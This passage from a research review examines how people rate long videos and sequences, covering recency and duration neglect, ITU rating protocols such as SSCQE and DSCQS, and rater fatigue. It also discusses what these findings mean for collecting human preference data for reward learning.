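It can explain the recency effect among raters who answered only at the end, if watching half a minute of changing pictures counts as a complex task. It is less able to explain the results from raters who judged continuously, because it usually predicts recency when people respond as they go.

One possible repair is to count every slider movement as an item. Thirty seconds of rating would then be a long series, and a primacy effect might cancel the recency effect. But this would work only if the two effects were about equal, and it would still leave unexplained why the same 30 seconds aren't a long series for a rater without a slider.

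It seems more likely that moving a slider isn't a step-by-step response in the model's sense. A juror who answers after each witness revises a verdict on the whole case, so the last revision is the final verdict. A rater with a quality slider reports how the picture looks now and has to form an overall rating separately. The model has little in it about how one kind of answer affects the other. The findings of Hands and Avons therefore don't refute the model, but explaining them with it requires a further assumption about what the slider changes.

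### Jurors, auditors and children

Experiments with separate pieces of evidence mostly confirm that people give later pieces more weight when they revise an opinion after each one. They give less support to the prediction that complex tasks produce this recency effect whether people answer after each piece or only at the end.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Those who judged the probability of guilt after every piece put it at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and the order also affected their verdicts. Others read all of each side's evidence before judging it, and the order made no significant difference to their final probabilities or verdicts.

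A legal case is complex enough that the model predicts recency in both groups. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who saw the evidence together fitted it into a story and judged it by how coherent the events were. However, this group gave two judgments instead of one, because they answered after each side's evidence.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The average probability of guilt was 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, but the difference was not significant. So coming last didn't give evidence much extra weight by itself, though it seems to have done so when people also responded to that evidence one piece at a time.

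Auditors have shown a similar pattern. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) studied 251 auditors and found no order effect when the evidence was consistent, as the model predicts. In one of its experiments, auditors gave later evidence more weight when they revised their beliefs step by step, but not when they answered at the end.

The order of evidence can matter even when all of it points the same way. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, found that the size of the recency effect depended mainly on the difference in value between two items, whether or not both pointed the same way. A running average behaves like this. If each new item has weight *w*, swapping two items changes the final opinion by *w*² times the gap between them. With a weight of 0.5, two favourable items worth 0.6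 and 0.9 produce an order effect of 0.075. Training people to understand the task and assess the evidence did not remove the recency effect.

Studying children can help test whether recency comes from forgetting. In *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (2018), Schlottmann asked 80 children, aged about 6 or 9, to make judgments based on a series of four cards. In one task, each card showed whether a child in a story had been naughty or nice that month, and participants helped Santa decide how good the child had been all year. Participants showed strong recency when they updated their judgment after each card, especially the younger ones, but no recency when they judged only at the end.

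If the children had forgotten the early cards, the recency effect should have appeared both times. Most of them did the updating task first, so practice might have helped them later, but Schlottmann ran another group in the reverse order to check. Four cards are much easier to remember than a long video, so forgetting could still matter with videos.

Asking for judgments along the way can alter later ones. *The cost of asking* reports four experiments using organisational opinion surveys, with 868 people in total, and in all four, evaluations biased later judgments. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an earlier study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that affected their final one. A rater who has moved a slider down early in a clip may also feel committed to that low opinion. Continuous rating could then reduce recency by strengthening the influence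 of early judgments, without making the overall rating more accurate.

Order may matter less when people judge items separately without having to combine them. In the first experiment of *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), people gave feedback on an AI model's correct and incorrect explanations during a single debugging session. They usually agreed with the model when it had placed a box correctly and seldom agreed when it hadn't. The order of the correct and incorrect explanations had at most a limited effect on the quality of their feedback, although several early failures may have made people rely on the model less in difficult cases.

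### With the whole record in view

In the best-known early demonstration of duration neglect, people judged the discomfort ratings 2, 5, 8 and 2, 5, 8, 4 with all the numbers in front of them, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, suspected that lists of numbers lead people to neglect duration, because averaging a column of numbers feels more natural than adding it up. They gave 113 students descriptions of 36 uncomfortable episodes lasting 15 to 50 minutes, with a discomfort rating for every five minutes. Some students saw the ratings as lists and others as bar graphs. Every graph had room for ten bars, so a 15-minute episode left seven spaces empty. The students rated how bad each episode was overall, from 0 to 100.

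When people saw lists of numbers, their overall ratings hardly changed with duration. When they saw graphs, the ratings rose significantly from 15 to 25 minutes and again from 25 to 35. A third group saw lists with ten slots, so that the empty slots drew attention to duration, but this group neglected duration about as much as the group with ordinary lists.

In a second experiment, with 120 students, participants partly neglected duration again when Liersch and McKenzie cut off the graph's horizontal axis at the end of each episode. The students had apparently been judging how much of the display the bars filled. That share is proportional to the total discomfort if every display represents 50 minutes, but to the average if the display ends with the episode.

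Liersch and McKenzie also worked out which rule best explained each student's ratings:

| Display | Adding | Averaging | Peak and end | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number list | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| Number list with ten slots | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Graph with room for 50 minutes | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |
| Graph cut off at the end of the episode | 13% | 44% | 33% | 10% |

The graph eliminated duration neglect in the group averages, but only 37% of students mainly added up the bars. About a third still relied on the peak and end, although they could have used every bar. A display can change how people combine moments without making them all use the same rule.

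The individual results also weaken some of the older evidence for the peak-end rule, because they show that a minority who use the rule can make it look plausible for the whole group. With the ordinary list, the group's average ratings correlated at 0.87 with a plain average and 0.84 with the peak and end, so either rule looked plausible. After Liersch and McKenzie removed the 19% of students who mainly used the peak and end, the correlations were 0.95 with the plain average and 0.63 with the peak and end.

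Liersch and McKenzie suggest a sequence that can show whether people judge an episode by its peak and end or by its plain average. Adding a 6 to the end of the series 2, 5, 8 lowers the average of the peak and end from 8 to 7, but raises the plain average from 5 to 5.25. If higher numbers are worse, someone who uses the peak and end would prefer the longer episode, and someone who uses the plain average would prefer the shorter one.

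None of these students had lived through the episodes, and they were given a score for every moment. Raters who watch a video have to produce those scores themselves. The experiments are strong evidence that people can neglect duration without forgetting anything, but they don't show how much forgetting adds to that neglect when people judge from memory.

### Asking a different question

The wording of the final question can matter even when the experience and the time since it are about the same. In the study by Scharbert and colleagues, everyone reported their moods several times a day for four weeks, then rated how much they agreed with "In general, I feel happy". In three of the four samples, people also answered one of two more specific questions, chosen at random. Some rated how happy they had felt over the past four weeks, and others estimated their average response to "I feel happy"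 in the earlier surveys.

Scharbert and colleagues then estimated how strongly the average of the reports, the happiest report and the last report each predicted the answer, holding the other two constant. On a standardised scale, where 0 means no influence, the last report had a weight of 0.14 for the general question, 0.10 for the question about the past four weeks and 0.04 for the question about the average response. The happiest report had weights of 0.13, 0.02 and 0.01 for the same three questions. The average had the most influence on all three, and its weight was highest, at 0.67, when people estimated their average response.

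So asking people for an average brought their answers closer to the actual average. The evidence for this is stronger for the peak than for the end. The question about average responses had only 374 answers, so the weight of the last report could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly below 0 to 0.13, which is nearly as high as its estimated weight for the other questions.

Even with the better wording, which asked about the average response, the peak had a weight of 0.21 when Scharbert and colleagues defined it as a person's happiest week instead of a single moment. This may be partly a statistical artefact, since a week makes up a quarter of the data in the average. The pattern also changed for anxiety, stress and energy, so a wording that works for happiness might not work for picture quality.

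Scharbert and colleagues think a general question prompts a quick, intuitive answer, while a question about specific past reports helps people recall and combine them. They had no firm prediction in advance because another theory implied the opposite, that a specific question makes people search their memories, where peaks and endings stand out. Their explanation is reasonable but still needs a direct test.

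### Forgetting, attention or the combining rule

These experiments suggest three reasons why an early moment might count for too little. The rater may have forgotten it, may never have taken it in, or may remember it but combine the moments in a way that favours later ones. The three explanations make different predictions about common remedies:

| Remedy | If raters forget | If raters don't pay attention | If the combining rule favours the end |
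|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Replaying the beginning just before the rating helps. Replaying everything in order helps less, because the beginning is again the oldest part. | A full replay helps, because it gives raters another chance to notice what they missed. | Raters who watch it all again still favour the end. |
| Note-taking | Notes help if raters consult them before answering. | Taking notes helps even if raters never reread them, provided that writing doesn't distract them from the screen. | Notes help only if they lead raters to weigh the moments differently. |
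| Continuous rating | It helps if the curve stays visible or if rating a moment makes it easier to remember. | It helps even if raters never see the curve. | It helps if raters summarise the whole curve, but may cause recency if they use the slider for a running verdict. |

Attention is the simplest explanation for Hands and Avons's result, because a slider makes people judge the picture from the start. But poor attention would give the ending extra weight only if people watched more carefully towards the end. Duanmu and colleagues saw people watch less carefully towards the end in their pilot study, and most of their later raters favoured the ending even with a key-pressing task to keep them watching.

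Forgetting is a plausible explanation of recency for material that is long or hard to put into words, but it can't explain why jurors and children showed recency when they answered step by step and not when they waited until the end. The combining rule explains that difference and the effects of graphs and question wording. It could also explain the slider result if raters without a slider keep a running average in their heads, while raters with one use it to track the current picture and form their overall impression separately. The evidence for this is indirect, because most of it involves words or numbers, while Hands and Avons's experiments used pictures.

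A better test would have all raters score the same clips with a slider, then show only half of the raters their own curves before asking for an overall rating. If the recency effect disappeared only for raters who saw their curves, the others had probably forgotten the beginning or combined the moments poorly. To tell which, the experimenters could replay the first 10 seconds to another group just before the overall rating. This should help raters who had forgotten the beginning, but it would also make the beginning the most recent thing they had seen, so a further group would need to rewatch a neutral part of the clip instead.

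## Which rating protocols were built for long sequences, and how well do they work?

Most standard rating methods are meant for clips of about ten seconds. The main method for longer material is SSCQE, in which raters move a slider throughout a programme to show how good the picture looks at each moment. Its results agree well with those of the short-clip methods, but there is still no standard way to turn the moment-to-moment ratings into one rating of the whole programme.

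The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications standards, publishes the two main guides to rating video quality. *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (BT.500-15, 2023) is for broadcasters and goes back to 1974. *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (P.910, 2023) is for researchers who study streaming and other video services. According to Pinson's *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* (2025), the techniques in both guides were obsolete by 2014 because they didn't reflect the move from cathode ray tubes to digital screens. ITU tried out newer methods in a separate standard, P.913, and merged it into P.910 once experts trusted them. ITU approved another edition of P.910 on 29 July 2026. That edition is in force, but so far only registered ITU users can open the text.

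### Methods for ten-second clips

The simplest method is to show one clip and ask for a score, which P.910 calls absolute category rating. A typical trial in BT.500 is three seconds of plain grey, ten seconds of video and ten more of grey. The rater answers during the clip or the second grey period, often by choosing one of five words from "excellent" (5) to "bad" (1). This is quick and resembles ordinary viewing, but the score depends partly on which other clips the rater has seen. One variant reduces this effect by showing the whole set three times, discarding the first round of scores and averaging the other two, but it takes about 45 seconds per clip instead of 23.

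Raters who see only one clip can also miss certain faults. *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation* (2011), a review by the US government's Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, gives the example of altered colours. People expect colours to vary with the lighting, so they may not notice the change unless they see the original.

In degradation category rating, the rater watches the original for ten seconds, a grey screen for three seconds, and the damaged copy for ten seconds. The rater then has 5 to 11 seconds to score the damage from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). Experimenters can show the pair twice if the faults are very small or the pictures move.

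A rater who knows which clip is the original may expect the other to look worse, so the double stimulus continuous quality scale (DSCQS) hides which is which. The rater watches clips A and B, one of which is the original, then watches both again and marks the quality of each on its own continuous line. The experimenters use only the difference between the two marks, so a lenient rater who gives the clips 80 and 55 and a strict one who gives them 60 and 35 both contribute a difference of 25.

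DSCQS also makes ratings less dependent on the other clips in the session. ITU describes an experiment in which four laboratories showed the same test clips alongside others with mostly mild or mostly severe faults. Raters scored the test clips lower when the other faults were mostly mild if they used degradation rating or a direct comparison method, but the laboratories found no such effect with DSCQS.

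But DSCQS requires two scores, and in *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies* (2003), Pinson and Wolf reported that raters fairly often swapped them by accident. For one clip, most of the differences between the two scores were scattered around 77 points, but one rater's was −75.

Experimenters sometimes want to know which of two versions people prefer, and neither version has to be the original. In comparison category rating, raters score the second clip against the first on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). In pair comparison, they can just choose one, much as Christiano and colleagues' raters did. The number of pairs grows quickly if every version is compared with every other, from 45 pairs for 10 versions to 190 for 20. The ITU therefore allows experimenters to use a sample of the pairs or divide them among raters.

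The last method, SAMVIQ (subjective assessment of multimedia video quality), gives raters control over playback. They see several versions of one scene, can replay them in any order, and can change their scores before moving on. The versions include a labelled original and an unlabelled copy of it. About 30% of raters are influenced by the label and give the original a perfect 100 but the identical copy a much lower score.

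The 2011 review describes an experiment in which the same people rated the same mobile videos with several of these methods. The scores correlated very highly, so the main differences were in time and effort:

| Method | Seconds per rating | Ease of use (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single clip, five levels | 12 | 4.33 |
| Single clip, eleven levels | 14 | 3.25 |
| Degradation rating | 20 | 3.92 |
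| SAMVIQ | 29 | 3.48 |
| DSCQS | 41 | 3.31 |

Replaying clips seems to make each rater's answers more precise. In another study in the review, scores from 15 people using SAMVIQ were as precise as scores from more than 22 people rating single clips, though SAMVIQ took about twice as long. Yet in the 2023 edition of P.910, ITU listed letting raters replay clips and adding more levels to a scale under "controversial changes to the methods".

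### How long should a clip be?

Rating clips in pairs gets harder as the clips get longer, because the rater must remember the first clip while watching the second. With two ten-second clips and a three-second gap, the rater answers 23 seconds after the first clip starts. With two three-minute clips, the delay would be more than six minutes. The ITU also notes that, in degradation rating, showing each clip for more than ten seconds doesn't help raters grade it.

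In *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested whether raters need as much as ten seconds of video to judge its quality. They made five damaged versions of each of four scenes (four compressed and one blurred) and cut each version to 1.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. Twenty-four students rated all 100 damaged clips against the originals, using a form of DSCQS that showed each clip once. The researchers excluded one student for inconsistent scores.

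The average gap between scores for the original and damaged versions grew a little as clip length increased from 1.5 to 7 seconds, then shrank slightly at 10. The only reliable differences were between the 1.5-second clips and those of 5, 7 and 10 seconds. Longer clips widened the gap most for moderate compression. They made no significant difference for the two most heavily damaged versions, where the faults were obvious almost at once.

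Mercer Moss and colleagues treat a larger difference as a sign of greater accuracy, which is reasonable when one clip is in fact worse. But a rater who exaggerated every fault would also produce larger differences. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that raters notice damage within a few seconds than that their scores are correct.

When the researchers asked afterwards for the shortest clip length raters felt confident judging, 12 raters said five seconds, eight said three, and none said ten. The researchers recommend five-second clips for DSCQS tests, which would shorten a trial from 25 seconds to 15 if voting takes five seconds. The project page *Optimal Presentation Duration for Video Quality Assessment* (Moss, Wang and colleagues, 2015) extends the recommendation to single-clip tests.

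This advice applies only to scenes that hardly change, which the researchers chose deliberately. In the one partial exception, a shot of some bottles, the camera zoomed out for about seven seconds and then stopped, leaving a still picture with some text in it. For this scene alone, the ten-second clips produced a much larger difference than the seven-second ones. Mercer Moss and colleagues think that faults were easier to see once the picture was still. A rater who saw only the first five seconds would have missed the still picture.

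Much longer clips may make raters more lenient. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared clips of 10, 15 and 30 seconds with clips of one, two and four minutes. Raters gave the longer clips higher scores, especially when the picture quality was high. The experimenters suggested that raters had become absorbed in the content and less critical of the picture. If so, a 4 for a ten-second clip may not mean the same thing as a 4 for a four-minute video.

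### Rating with a slider

The ITU introduced SSCQE because a ten-second sample of compressed video might not represent the service viewers received. The ITU also wanted test conditions closer to watching television at home.

The rater watches each programme once, without seeing the original, and rates its current quality by moving a slider with 10 centimetres of travel. The slider has no spring, so it stays where the rater leaves it, and a computer records its position twice a second. Each programme lasts at least five minutes, and several can follow one another without a break. A ten-minute programme therefore produces 1,200 readings per rater, whereas an overall rating produces one.

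Experimenters can average the raters' readings into a curve that shows when the quality changed. They can also count how often the readings fell at each level, which shows how much of the programme was poor but discards the order of events. Neither gives an overall rating. The ITU suggests experimenters could get one by calibrating the counts using DSCQS ratings of representative ten-second samples, or by giving later readings more weight, as Hamberg and de Ridder did. The 2023 edition of BT.500 still describes both methods as under study.

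A related method, simultaneous double stimulus for continuous evaluation, shows the original and the damaged copy side by side. Raters know which is which and move the slider between 100 (no difference) and 0. They don't have to remember the original, but Pinson and Wolf point out that raters have to keep shifting their attention between the two pictures.

SSCQE has never become very popular. The 2011 review by the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences calls it the fastest method, because raters never stop to vote, but reports that the testing community "has not warmed to this method". It suggests that the data may be too awkward to analyse, and adds that people holding a phone may have no hand free for a slider. SSCQE is not among the five methods in the 2023 edition of P.910. P.913, the standard that ITU merged into P.910, advised caution with streamed video whose quality varies slowly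 over a long period, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards.

Streaming engineers have largely had people rate short clips and used software to estimate the quality of longer sessions. SIGMM Records' *Finalization of Recommendation Series P.1204, a Multi-Model Video Quality Evaluation Standard* describes 26 tests, each with at least 24 raters, that produced five-point ratings for about 5,000 sequences. Engineers used these ratings to develop and check software that predicts video quality. According to GlobalSpec, one such program scores clips of 5 to 10 seconds and also scores each second, and another standard can combine the per-second scores into a score for a session of one to five minutes. This saves raters time, but the session score depends on the rule used to combine the per-second scores.

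### Do sliders and short clips give the same answer?

Pinson and Wolf tested SSCQE by having people re-rate clips from six earlier experiments. Three of those experiments had used a comparison scale, two had used DSCQS, and one had used SSCQE on one-minute videos. In the new test, 20 raters each used a slider while watching 30 minutes of video. The video contained 185 different damaged clips, each 8 or 9 seconds long, in 45-second blocks of five scenes. The raters were in two groups that saw the blocks in different orders.

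The raters also saw the undamaged originals, but didn't know which ones they were. Pinson and Wolf subtracted each rater's score for the original from that rater's score for the damaged version and added 100. If a rater gave the original 80 and the damaged version 55, the result was 75. This technique, called hidden reference removal, gives SSCQE one of the advantages of DSCQS. Without it, the squared correlation with the earlier scores was 0.05 lower on average.

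The slider readings matched the earlier ratings closely:

| Earlier method | Earlier raters | Clips in both tests | Correlation | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparison scale, first test | 32 | 20 | 0.961 | 4.55 |
| Comparison scale, second test | 32 | 20 | 0.963 | 5.55 |
| Comparison scale, third test | 32 | 20 | 0.888 | 9.60 |
| DSCQS, high-quality video | 67 | 35 | 0.782 | 5.34 |
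| DSCQS, wide range of quality | 80 | 90 | 0.917 | 5.70 |
| SSCQE | 32 | 20 | 0.929 | 7.24 |
| All six | | 205 | 0.936 | 6.01 |

The total is 205 because 20 clips belonged to both DSCQS tests and counted twice. The correlation was lowest, at 0.782, in a test where nearly all the clips were good, because there was little variation to predict. The typical error in that test was no larger than in the others.

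The combined correlation of 0.936 somewhat overstates how well the methods agree, because Pinson and Wolf first stretched and shifted the scores from each earlier test to fit the slider scale, which automatically lined up the tests' averages. The separate correlations are a fairer guide, and they show that the methods mostly agreed on which clips were better, but not that a score of 60 means the same in all of them.

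Four laboratories had taken part in the larger DSCQS test. The slider ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 with the results from three of them, and those three correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 with one another. So switching to a slider changed the results hardly more than changing laboratories did. The fourth laboratory's results agreed less well with both the slider ratings and the other three laboratories' results, for reasons nobody has documented.

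This agreement depended on when Pinson and Wolf read the slider. After a switch from a poor scene to an undamaged one, raters needed about 6 to 8 seconds to move the slider to the right position, so Pinson and Wolf used only the last reading from each clip. That still failed for one clip whose quality dropped sharply in its final two seconds. The new raters gave it about 80, while the earlier slider group had reacted faster and given it the equivalent of about 60. Without that clip, the correlation with the earlier SSCQE test rises from 0.929 to 0.962.

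Clip order also affected the ratings. One group saw a VHS clip near the start, when they had seen studio-quality video only in training, and several people rated it as perfect. The other group saw it later and gave it scores closer to those from the original experiment. The other four VHS clips in the same block showed the same effect more weakly. Excluding the five VHS clips raises the correlation for the third comparison test from 0.888 to 0.986. Pinson and Wolf recommend using at least two random orders, and ideally a different one for every rater.

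### Does a rater's memory last only 15 seconds?

Pinson and Wolf also concluded that slider ratings depended on at most the last 9 to 15 seconds of video. They had three reasons.

First, the slider reading at the end of a clip agreed with the scores of people who had watched only that clip, which suggests that the preceding minutes had little effect on the reading. However, all the clips in a block had passed through the same video system, so the earlier clips would often have been similar in quality to the one being rated. The change of scene may also have prompted raters to start afresh.

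Second, they compared the two groups of SSCQE raters, who had seen the same nine-second extracts in different surroundings. The two groups' ratings correlated poorly during the first three seconds of an extract, but the correlation settled at 0.92 to 0.94 after seven seconds. This analysis used only 20 clips.

The third analysis used the two orders in the new test. Because the groups saw the blocks in different orders, the same clip could follow good video for one group and bad video for the other. Pinson and Wolf predicted one group's rating from the other's with this equation:

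$$D = w_0 + w_1 A + w_2 B + w_3 C$$

*D* is the second group's current rating, and *A* is the first group's rating of the same moment. *B* is how much the first group's rating has changed over the past *t* seconds, and *C* is how far the second group's rating was above the first group's *t* seconds ago. The weights *w* are fitted to the data. If the second group has just come from a bad clip and its slider is still too low, *C* is negative and helps predict the low rating. If that earlier difference no longer matters, the weight on *C* should be zero.

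The weights for *B* and *C* became indistinguishable from zero once *t* reached about 14 seconds. Pinson and Wolf repeated the analysis with other data, including an unbroken one-minute scene that gave raters no cue to start afresh, and again found that past ratings stopped helping after about 15 seconds. Earlier material could still have a weak influence, since a weight indistinguishable from zero may be small but nonzero. But to avoid carry-over between conditions, ITU's rule for the side-by-side slider method discards the first 100 seconds of each new one, which seems a long time by comparison.

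These results don't show that raters forget what they saw after 15 seconds. Raters use the slider to report how the picture looks now, so even someone who remembered the whole programme perfectly should ignore a fault that ended a minute ago. In their instructions, Pinson and Wolf also encouraged raters to respond to rapid changes, and they warn that other instructions might have given a different result. Some of the 15 seconds may also be the time raters take to notice a change and move the slider.

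An overall rating covers the whole programme, so old faults should count towards it, as the worst moments did in the 24-minute study by Aldridge, Hands and colleagues. Even Hamberg and de Ridder's formula, which has a 26-second decay constant, puts more than half the weight in a long video on material over 15 seconds old. A rater can therefore ignore an early fault while using the slider and still count it in the overall rating a few minutes later.

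Pinson and Wolf advise test designers not to expect long sequences to produce inherently different slider ratings from short ones. That advice follows from their results, but it doesn't mean that rating a 15-second clip can replace an overall rating of a long video. They cite earlier work in which the DSCQS rating of a 30-second clip differed from the average slider rating over the same 30 seconds.

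### What carries over to reward learning

Some of ITU's precautions are easy to adopt for reward learning. It recommends starting the first session with about five practice clips whose scores don't count, showing raters the range of faults in advance, and repeating some clips to check for consistency. As with the VHS clips, a rater who hasn't yet seen a good output may give a mediocre one full marks, and a reward model would learn from that score as though it meant the same as a later one.

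Reward learning makes this problem worse, because the policy usually improves during training. If raters judge a clip more harshly when most of the others are good, an output of the same quality could score lower in the last week of training than in the first. Comparisons may not fully solve this, since the four laboratories also found context effects with their comparison method. But that method used graded answers, and a simple choice between two outputs might be less sensitive to context.

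Slider delay would be a serious problem if continuous ratings were used as rewards for individual steps. Suppose a robot drops a cup 20 seconds into a video and picks it up two seconds later. A rater who takes six seconds to move the slider would give the lowest score after the robot had recovered, and training would discourage the wrong action. Shifting every rating curve six seconds earlier would help, but people react at different speeds, and Gros and Chateau's listeners adjusted faster to a drop in quality than to an improvement.

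Hidden references are harder to transfer because a video generated from a sentence has no original to compare it with, unlike an edited video or a translation. SAMVIQ can be run without a reference, but ITU warns that the spread of the scores is then "dramatically increased". Developers could include the same few outputs in every rater's session and subtract each rater's average score for them from that rater's other scores. That would correct for strict and lenient raters, but it wouldn't show raters what a perfect output looks like.

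The methods also assume that the rater only watches. ITU limits P.910 to "non-interactive" assessment of one-way quality. That roughly fits someone reading a stranger's conversation with a chatbot, but not someone rating a conversation they took part in.

The biggest difference is in what counts as a fault. On the degradation scale, an imperceptible fault gets the top score. This suits television, because compression that nobody can see does viewers no harm. But when the coding agent wrote a website in the wrong folder, the mistake was almost imperceptible for 20 steps and ruined the result. The same goes for the chatbot that contradicted its earlier instructions about the e-reader. Raters who missed these faults might agree closely and all be wrong.

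ITU also allows experimenters to measure how quickly and accurately people find information or read text in a picture, instead of asking for their opinion of it. This kind of test comes closer to what reward learning needs. A separate standard, P.912, covers tasks such as reading licence plates and evaluating medical images, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Subjective Video Quality Test Standards*. Similarly, developers could ask a rater which folder the agent was working in at step 10 and check the answer. A wrong answer would show that the rater had missed something important, though a right one wouldn't show how much weight the rater gave that detail in the verdict.

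## How long can a rater work before the judgments get worse?

ITU's guide for broadcasters, BT.500, limits a rating session to half an hour but cites no experiment alongside that limit. Studies of longer sessions have mostly found that judgments get slightly worse or not at all. *The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue* (Schatz, Egger and Masuch, 2012) found that people's quality ratings were still reliable after 90 minutes. Research on sustained attention suggests that raters get worse much sooner when they have to find one silent mistake among hundreds of steps, which the people in that study did not have to do.

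### What a flagging rater does to the data

People use the word "fatigue" for several problems that probably affect ratings in different ways:

| Problem | Likely effect on the ratings |
|---|---|
| Tiredness: careful thought takes more effort | More random error, and more reliance on things that are easy to judge, such as length or polish |
| Falling attention: the rater looks at the material without taking it in | Missed faults |
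| Boredom: the rater loses interest and answers from habit | Long runs of the same answer, and missed faults |
| Drifting standards: the rater gets used to the faults, or fed up with them | A systematic shift in the scores |
| Deliberate low effort: the rater does the least that will be accepted | Random answers, or a shift towards the quickest option |

Random error does the least harm. Suppose an alert rater would prefer one clip to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in total reward. If a tired rater guesses on a fifth of such comparisons, the figure falls to 68%, and the reward model learns a difference of about 0.78. The model still gives the better clip a higher reward, and more comparisons make that ranking more certain.

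Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a systematic shift in raters' judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe an example in which raters give 20% of their answers under stressful conditions that make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. The overall preference for that response rises from 50% to 53%, however many answers are collected, and the reward model learns a reward difference of 0.12 where there should be none.

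Training can magnify a difference of that size. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, training multiplies the odds of the favoured response by *e* to the power of the reward difference divided by the penalty strength. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the reward difference of 0.12 would more than triple the odds.

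The judgments of raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also shift in the same direction. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The researchers chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among raters who compare AI outputs.

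Missed faults are the most serious problem for long material, because they look like ties. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes a rater's choice with this equation:

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in reward a careful rater would find, and ℓ is the log odds that the actual rater chooses the better output. The multiplier β represents attention, and η represents any habit unrelated to quality, such as choosing the longer answer. The usual formula assumes that β is 1 and η is 0.

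Suppose a silent failure makes one trajectory worse by 3. Fully attentive raters would choose the other one 95% of the time. If attention, β, is only 0.1, they choose it 57% of the time, and the reward model scores the two nearly equally. If the failed trajectory also looks tidier, so that η is −0.5, the share falls to 45% and most raters choose the failure. Xing calls such a comparison "hard because hidden" rather than "hard because close". When attention is low, the number of answers needed to tell which output is better grows with 1/β², so halving β quadruples that number.

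Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, output A is best, B is second and C is worst. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easier to see. The standard reward model ranks B above A because B's large win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins. The same could happen if fresh raters compared B with C and tired raters compared the other pairs.

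Xing also found signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The strengths of voters' preferences were more cyclical than chance would explain, and no single set of scores can reproduce that pattern. Uneven attention would cause it, but so would differences in voters' tastes.

### The half-hour rule

ITU's other session rules account for changes in the rater. Experimenters discard the scores for about five practice clips in the first session and about three clips at the start of each later session. They present the clips in random order and arrange the test conditions so that any effects of tiredness or adaptation balance out from session to session.

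Balancing the order in which raters see the methods works well against a steady drift. Suppose scores rise by 0.3 points between the first and second halves of a session. If every rater sees compression method X first and method Y second, Y will seem 0.3 points better than it is. If half the raters see Y first, the drift adds 0.15 points to each method's average, so the comparison is fair.

Balancing can also spread tired raters evenly over the pairs, which should help prevent reversals like the one in Xing's example. But it can't recover faults that everyone misses when tired. It also doesn't reduce the effect of tiredness that builds up within a single item, because the last minute of a video normally comes last for every rater.

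Laboratories often treat the half-hour limit as a convention. *A Subjective and Objective Study of Space-Time Subsampled Video Quality* (2021) split about 90 minutes of each rater's time into three 30-minute sessions to avoid fatigue. *Subjective and Objective Analysis of Streamed Gaming Videos* (2022) also used three sessions of about 30 minutes, on alternating days, with an optional break in the middle. Even so, about a third of the participants who answered a questionnaire reported some dizziness, which the researchers thought might make ratings of gaming video less reliable. A limit that suits one kind of video may therefore be too long for another.

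Other laboratories run sessions much longer than half an hour. *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (2019) used 252 minutes of video, in sequences of one to six minutes. It divided the test into four parts of about an hour and a half, each with about an hour of rating, because earlier work had warned of fatigue and boredom beyond 90 minutes.

### What happens in longer sessions

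Schatz and colleagues ran the most direct test of the limit, and their results support the longer sessions. In three laboratory studies, people rated audio, video and web browsing over connections of varying quality while the researchers tracked fatigue with a questionnaire, eye-blink rates and heart recordings. People showed signs of fatigue, but their ratings were still reliable after 90 minutes of active testing, and the researchers recommend staying within that time. The mix of tasks may have helped by preventing boredom. Aldridge, Hands and colleagues found no fatigue in their slider study with 24-minute sequences.

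Ratings can drift even when they are reliable. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* describes a long test in which people rated computer-generated background sounds, and their scores rose slightly but significantly towards the end. The researchers saw a similar effect in a test of wind noise in cars. They suspect that listeners got used to the faults. If so, the listeners' standards drifted, which would affect individual scores more than comparisons, since both items in a pair would gain about equally.

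The best evidence that long sessions make judgments worse comes from *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, in which 72 people scored about 14,000 spoken answers from an English exam under four work schedules. Of these answers, 5,446 had a "true" score assigned in advance, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions, each four times as long as the ITU allows.

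Research on vigilance suggests the opposite. In the signal-watching tasks described earlier, half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes, so most of the decline in a rater's judgments could occur within a single half-hour session.

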